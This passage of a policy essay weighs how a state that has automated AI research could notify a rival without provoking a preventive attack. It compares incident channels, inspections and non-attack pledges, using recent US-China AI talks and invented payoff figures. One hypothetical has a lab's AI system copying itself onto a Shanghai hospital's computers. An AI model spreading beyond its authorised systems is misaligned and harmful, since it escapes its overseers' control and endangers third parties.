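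Kreps observes that nuclear systems are visible and countable, while software is easy to copy, conceal or disclose selectively. A state that has automated AI research should therefore be able to hide it more easily than a reactor, which makes silence more useful. The same difference hurts a state that hasn't automated its research, because it should find a denial harder to prove.

The most dangerous period for a nuclear programme also usually ends once the state has tested a bomb and can deliver it, because a rival that attacks then risks losing a city. After that, the state has less need to hide. Automated AI research has no obvious equivalent to this milestone. Its military results might arrive gradually, with cyberweapons one month and better missile guidance the next year, so a government that planned to stay silent until it was safe to speak might not know when that was.

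## Forms of notification that would give less reason to attack

A government that can't rely on silence might look for a way to give notice without provoking an attack. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is a partial model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that he said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent.

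Within a week, both governments published their versions of the deal, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same words, but with "AI" instead of "SI". Neither text, as quoted, defines "incident".

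The two countries also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead it and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the agenda item closest to a capability notice, because governments that test models in the same way could more easily agree on what counts as crossing a threshold. But exchanging these practices would not oblige either government to share its test results.

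A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover, or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of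 military SI*. None of these reports mentions the incident channel being in operation. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What an incident channel leaves out

The experts who spoke to VOA proposed that states notify each other of harms and break-ins, rather than of crossing a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguished deliberate attacks using AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

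If the channel doesn't require states to report crossing a capability threshold, the governments don't have to agree on what automated AI research is, and neither has to tell the other that it is growing stronger. The channel also avoids the problem of unravelling, in which silence is taken as an admission, because nobody has promised to send capability notices.

But the government in the opening case would have nothing to report, because its laboratory has had no accident. Its rival might get no warning until the laboratory lost control of a system, perhaps months after the research became automated. The channel might also leave a harmless but frightening change unexplained, such as soldiers appearing around a data centre. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts, a government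 could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Incident notices could also reveal that a country has automated AI research. Suppose an AI system that runs an American laboratory's experiments copies itself onto a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Beijing would want to know what the system can do and who was supervising it, and an honest answer would disclose the automation. A government that wanted to hide the automation would therefore have a reason to delay the notice or leave out facts that the hospital needed.

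A fixed form for incident notices might reduce this problem. The form could cover what the AI system is doing, which computers it has reached and how to shut it out, but omit what the system was doing before the accident. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed by VOA, thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. He also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Capability notices would need similar rules, since a government can't report that a capability threshold has been crossed if its own companies haven't disclosed it.

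Capability notices about dangers both states share would probably be the easiest to add, and the US-China AI dialogue may already have room for them. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

### Comparing the alternatives

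A rival told that AI research has been automated may see the sender as the danger. To be safe, the notice must make the rival expect either to gain less or to lose more by attacking.

In the version of the earlier sabotage example where the victim may retaliate, the rival loses 25 by attacking, including the risk of retaliation. The attack has a 50% chance of success, and success saves the rival from a loss of 80 if the crossing has happened. If the victim says nothing, the rival thinks a crossing is 40% likely, so it expects to gain 0.4 × 0.5 × 80 = 16 and doesn't attack. A plain notice raises its confidence to 95% and the expected gain to 38, so it attacks.

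The table shows how other forms of notification might change a rival's reason to attack. The numbers are invented, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

| Form of notice | What changes | Expected gain from attacking | Expected cost | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rival is 40% confident | 16 | 25 | No |
| Plain notice | Rival is 95% confident | 38 | 25 | Yes |
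| A year before the crossing | Rival has time to prepare, so its loss falls to 50 | about 24 | 25 | No, narrowly |
| Regular reports from both states | Attacker loses the other side's reports | 38 | 30 | Yes |
| With a pause and inspection | Loss falls to 20 if the pause holds | 9.5 | 25 | No |
| Through a third party | Attacker faces wider condemnation | 38 | 30 | Yes |
| Six months late | An attack averts only half the loss | 19 | 25 | No |
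| In broad bands | Rival is only 60% confident | 24 | 25 | No, narrowly |
| With a pledge not to attack | Breaking the pledge openly costs 15 more | 38 | 40 | No, narrowly |

### Giving notice early or on a schedule

A state could announce that it expects to automate its AI research in about a year. Its rival would then have time to protect its power grid, speed up its own research or negotiate, and so would lose less when the automation happened. But the rival could also spend the year planning a better attack. If the attack's chance of success rose from 50% to 60%, the rival's expected gain from attacking would be 0.95 × 0.6 × 50 = 28.5, and it would attack after all.

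Advance notice has worked for missile tests. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. The receiving state would see the launch anyway, and the notice keeps it from mistaking a test for an attack. Such notice doesn't shift the balance of power, so it is a better model for explaining unusual activity at a laboratory than for reporting automated research.

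The state giving advance notice would be the party most likely to cheat, by waiting until a few days before its AI research was fully automated and then blaming a bad forecast. The excuse would be hard to disprove, since existing forecasts of full automation differ by several years. A state that gave notice after every optimistic forecast could frighten its rival for years without reason. But if the forecast was roughly right and the sender honest, advance notice would give the rival more time than any other form of notification.

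Regular reports would depend less on forecasts. Every three months, each state could report what share of its AI research is done by AI systems, whether or not the figure had changed. Its rival could watch the share rise from 30% to 70% and start bargaining before it reached 100%. But once a report showed full automation, the rival would face nearly the same choice as after a plain notice. An attack would probably end the exchange of reports, but that loss would be small compared with the one the rival fears.

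A state close to full automation would be tempted to understate how much of its AI research is automated, for example by having a person sign off on each experiment and counting the work as human. The follower would be tempted as well as the leader, because the leader might attack it to keep a monopoly.

Quarterly reports could also come late. If the crossing happened just after a report, the rival wouldn't learn of it for three months. With research running at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would grow to 33 months in that time. Monthly reports would limit the lead to 15 months.

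Regular reporting can also stop for reasons unrelated to what is being reported. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces twice a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Russia said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. A missed AI report might therefore mean only that two governments had quarrelled. The rival would then have less reason to find the silence suspicious, but it would still lack the figures it needed most.

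### Pausing the research and inviting inspectors

A state could stop its automated research as soon as it recognised that its AI research had been automated, then notify its rival and invite inspectors to confirm the pause. This would address the fear behind a preventive attack, since the state's lead would stop growing. In the table, the rival's loss falls from 80 to 20 rather than to zero, because the state keeps the progress it has already made.

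The sender could cheat by moving the research to a data centre it hadn't declared, or by resuming once the inspectors left. The rival doesn't need to rule this out. If it thinks there is a chance *x* that the research will continue, its expected loss from waiting is 20 + 60*x*, and with these numbers it holds back as long as *x* is below about 54%.

Inspections, however, can make an attack easier. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). If proving compliance requires more transparency than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer to stop arming.

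Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to look for banned weapons, but what they saw could also help the United States plan attacks on Saddam Hussein's government. Saddam had some reason to fear this, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Coe and Vaynman also examine great-power competition between the world wars and superpower competition during the Cold War. The problem they describe is not rare, since the three cases together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

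The same trade-off can make an inspection backfire in the AI example. Suppose that before the inspection, the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the pause is a sham. Its expected gain from attacking is 0.95 × 0.5 × 50 = 23.75, just below the cost of 25. The inspectors find nothing wrong and its suspicion falls to 30%, but they also report which building houses the critical computers and how its power supply works. If this raises the attack's chance of success from 50% to 80%, the expected gain becomes 0.95 × 0.8 × 38, or about 29, so the rival has a stronger reason to attack even though it trusts the pause more. The inspectors would have to lower its suspicion to about 21% to bring the expected gain back down to the cost.

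AI-assisted inspections might reveal less, if they prove workable. A rival that already knew the site would learn less from an inspection that could help it attack, so the trade-off matters most for laboratories whose location or weak points are still secret.

The rival could also cheat by using the pause to catch up. If it is six months behind and keeps working, a six-month pause would use up the sender's whole lead. The sender would probably demand that the rival pause its most advanced research too, and then both sides would need inspectors. If the sender stopped before giving notice, the rival would have time to respond, because the sender's lead wouldn't grow while the message was on its way, even if that took two weeks. This design is the most reassuring in the table, but also the one a leading state would least want to accept.

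### Using a third party, or revealing less

A state could send its notice to an international body instead of directly to its rival. Incident notices have a precedent in the convention on nuclear accidents that states adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country that has an accident to notify any countries the radiation may reach, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

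A third party could examine the evidence behind a capability notice and pass on only a short conclusion. It could also vouch that the sender had paused, which would be more credible than the sender's own word. An attack on a laboratory under international supervision might bring wider condemnation, but Israel bombed the Osirak reactor while it was under international safeguards. If the third party only forwards the news, the rival will be as alarmed as it would be by a direct message.

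The sender could cheat by giving the third party incomplete records, and the rival could place a spy on the third party's staff. Relaying the notice would perhaps delay it by a few days, or by weeks if officials wanted to verify it first. Washington and Beijing would also have trouble agreeing on a third party. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak, while VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

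Delaying notice would protect the sender more directly. If it gave notice six months after automating AI research, some of the gains would already exist as theft-proof copies or finished weapons, and bombing the laboratory wouldn't undo them. But the rival would have little time to prepare. At ten times the old pace, a six-month head start would amount to five years of research at the old pace.

A rule that let states give notice six months late would leave them little need to cheat, except by stretching the six months to nine. But the delay could also make a rival more nervous in the meantime. If the rival's government knew that notices always came six months late, it could never be reassured by not having received one, so it would have to keep spying and might attack on suspicion.

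Reports in broad bands would come earlier. The two governments could agree to say only whether AI systems do less than a quarter of their AI research, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. A rival told that a laboratory had entered the top band might put the chance of full automation at 60%, just below the 62.5% at which it would attack. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and figures this coarse might qualify.

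The sender could cheat by keeping its official figure at 49%. Even if it was honest, the rival would get an early warning but no further notice as the share went from 60% to 100%, so it would not be told when research became fully automated. The protection would also wear off. After a laboratory had spent a year in the top band, its rival might assume that the research was fully automated and attack without further evidence.

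### What India and Pakistan agreed

A pledge not to attack would leave the rival's expected gain from an attack unchanged but increase what it would lose by attacking. India and Pakistan signed one in December 1988, after years in which India had considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, and not to encourage or take part in such an attack even indirectly. Each also sends the other an annual list of its installations, with their latitude and longitude.

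The agreement came into force in 1991. The two countries have exchanged lists every January since 1992, even after they fought in 1999 and 2025, and no attack on a listed site is known. This is encouraging because the lists contain the kind of information an attacker wants. But it is weak evidence that the pledge prevented attacks, since both countries also had nuclear weapons to deter attacks for most of that time.

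The agreement has no inspections, and in the first exchange each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its list. The pledge doesn't protect a site that a state hides, which gives the state some reason to be honest. With AI, a government might do the opposite and list every commercial data centre in the country, so that its rival couldn't tell which ones mattered.

A rival could break the pledge through covert sabotage. Suppose breaking it would add a loss of 15 in trust and diplomatic penalties, but only if someone proved that the rival was responsible. A missile strike would be obvious, so the rival's expected loss would rise from 25 to 40, above the expected gain of 38. Malicious code might have only a 30% chance of being traced. The pledge would then add only 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, for a total of 29.5, and the rival would still attack.

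Indian and Pakistani officials also have less to fear from each other's lists than Beijing might have from news of automated AI research, because a list of reactor locations doesn't reveal a sudden change in power. Bombing a reactor could also spread radiation across the border, which isn't a risk with a data centre. An annual list would be far too slow for AI research, so the pledge would need a separate notice, sent soon after the crossing. Both states would need to sign the pledge well before the crossing, because the declining state would have little reason to sign after receiving the notice.

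A pledge could make broad bands more useful. When a laboratory entered the top band, the rival would expect to gain 24 from an open attack and lose 40. Even if it later became 95% sure that research was fully automated, it would expect to gain only 38, so the pledge would still deter an open attack after the band's ambiguity no longer did. Covert sabotage would remain a problem, since the rival would lose only 29.5 by it.

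### Visible military uses and resilience

Some proposals would reduce the danger without relying on a notice. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. An inspector checking limits on AI would therefore have to look into both military and commercial secrets, which is a particularly severe form of the problem Coe and Vaynman identified.

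Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to make military AI recognisable rather than control AI in general. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including charging governments higher prices and entering markets that might otherwise exclude them.

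If this worked, a rival that received a capability notice could watch whether the sender was turning its research into weapons, and might wait for signs of that before considering an attack. But the standards would reveal little about the research itself, because the same automated laboratory could switch from improving a customer service model to improving a cyberweapon within a day. A member could also cheat by running a military model on unmarked civilian chips. The standards would offer less reassurance to a rival that feared hacking than to one that feared new aircraft.

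Frelinger and Mueller, two researchers at RAND, propose a strategy called AGI Rideout that relies on resilience instead. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if enough of its forces survive for it to respond. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. They aim to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible for American leaders, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

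Making the laboratory more resilient to attack could make even a plain notice safer. If spreading the work over more sites lowered an attack's chance of success from 50% to 30%, the rival's expected gain from attacking after a notice would be 0.95 × 0.3 × 80 = 22.8, less than the 25 it would lose by attacking. This wouldn't require the rival's trust or consent, or an agreement that either side could break. The sender could also give notice at once, without a pause or a six-month delay.

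Better Chinese defences would also reduce the incentive to attack. If China could protect its power grid and armed forces well enough to cut its expected loss from 80 to 50, its gain from attacking the same resilient laboratory would fall to about 14. An American government that wanted to give notice safely would therefore have some reason to welcome those defences, or even to share tools for fixing software flaws. This would be politically difficult while Washington is tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips. Some of the American capabilities that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could also look offensive to Beijing and increase the loss it fears.

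Resilience would do less to deter the cheapest sabotage. In the earlier example of covert code that costs 1 and works 10% of the time, the rival expects to gain 3.2 even if it receives no notice. Halving the chance of success would still leave a gain of 1.6, so the rival would try it with or without a notice.
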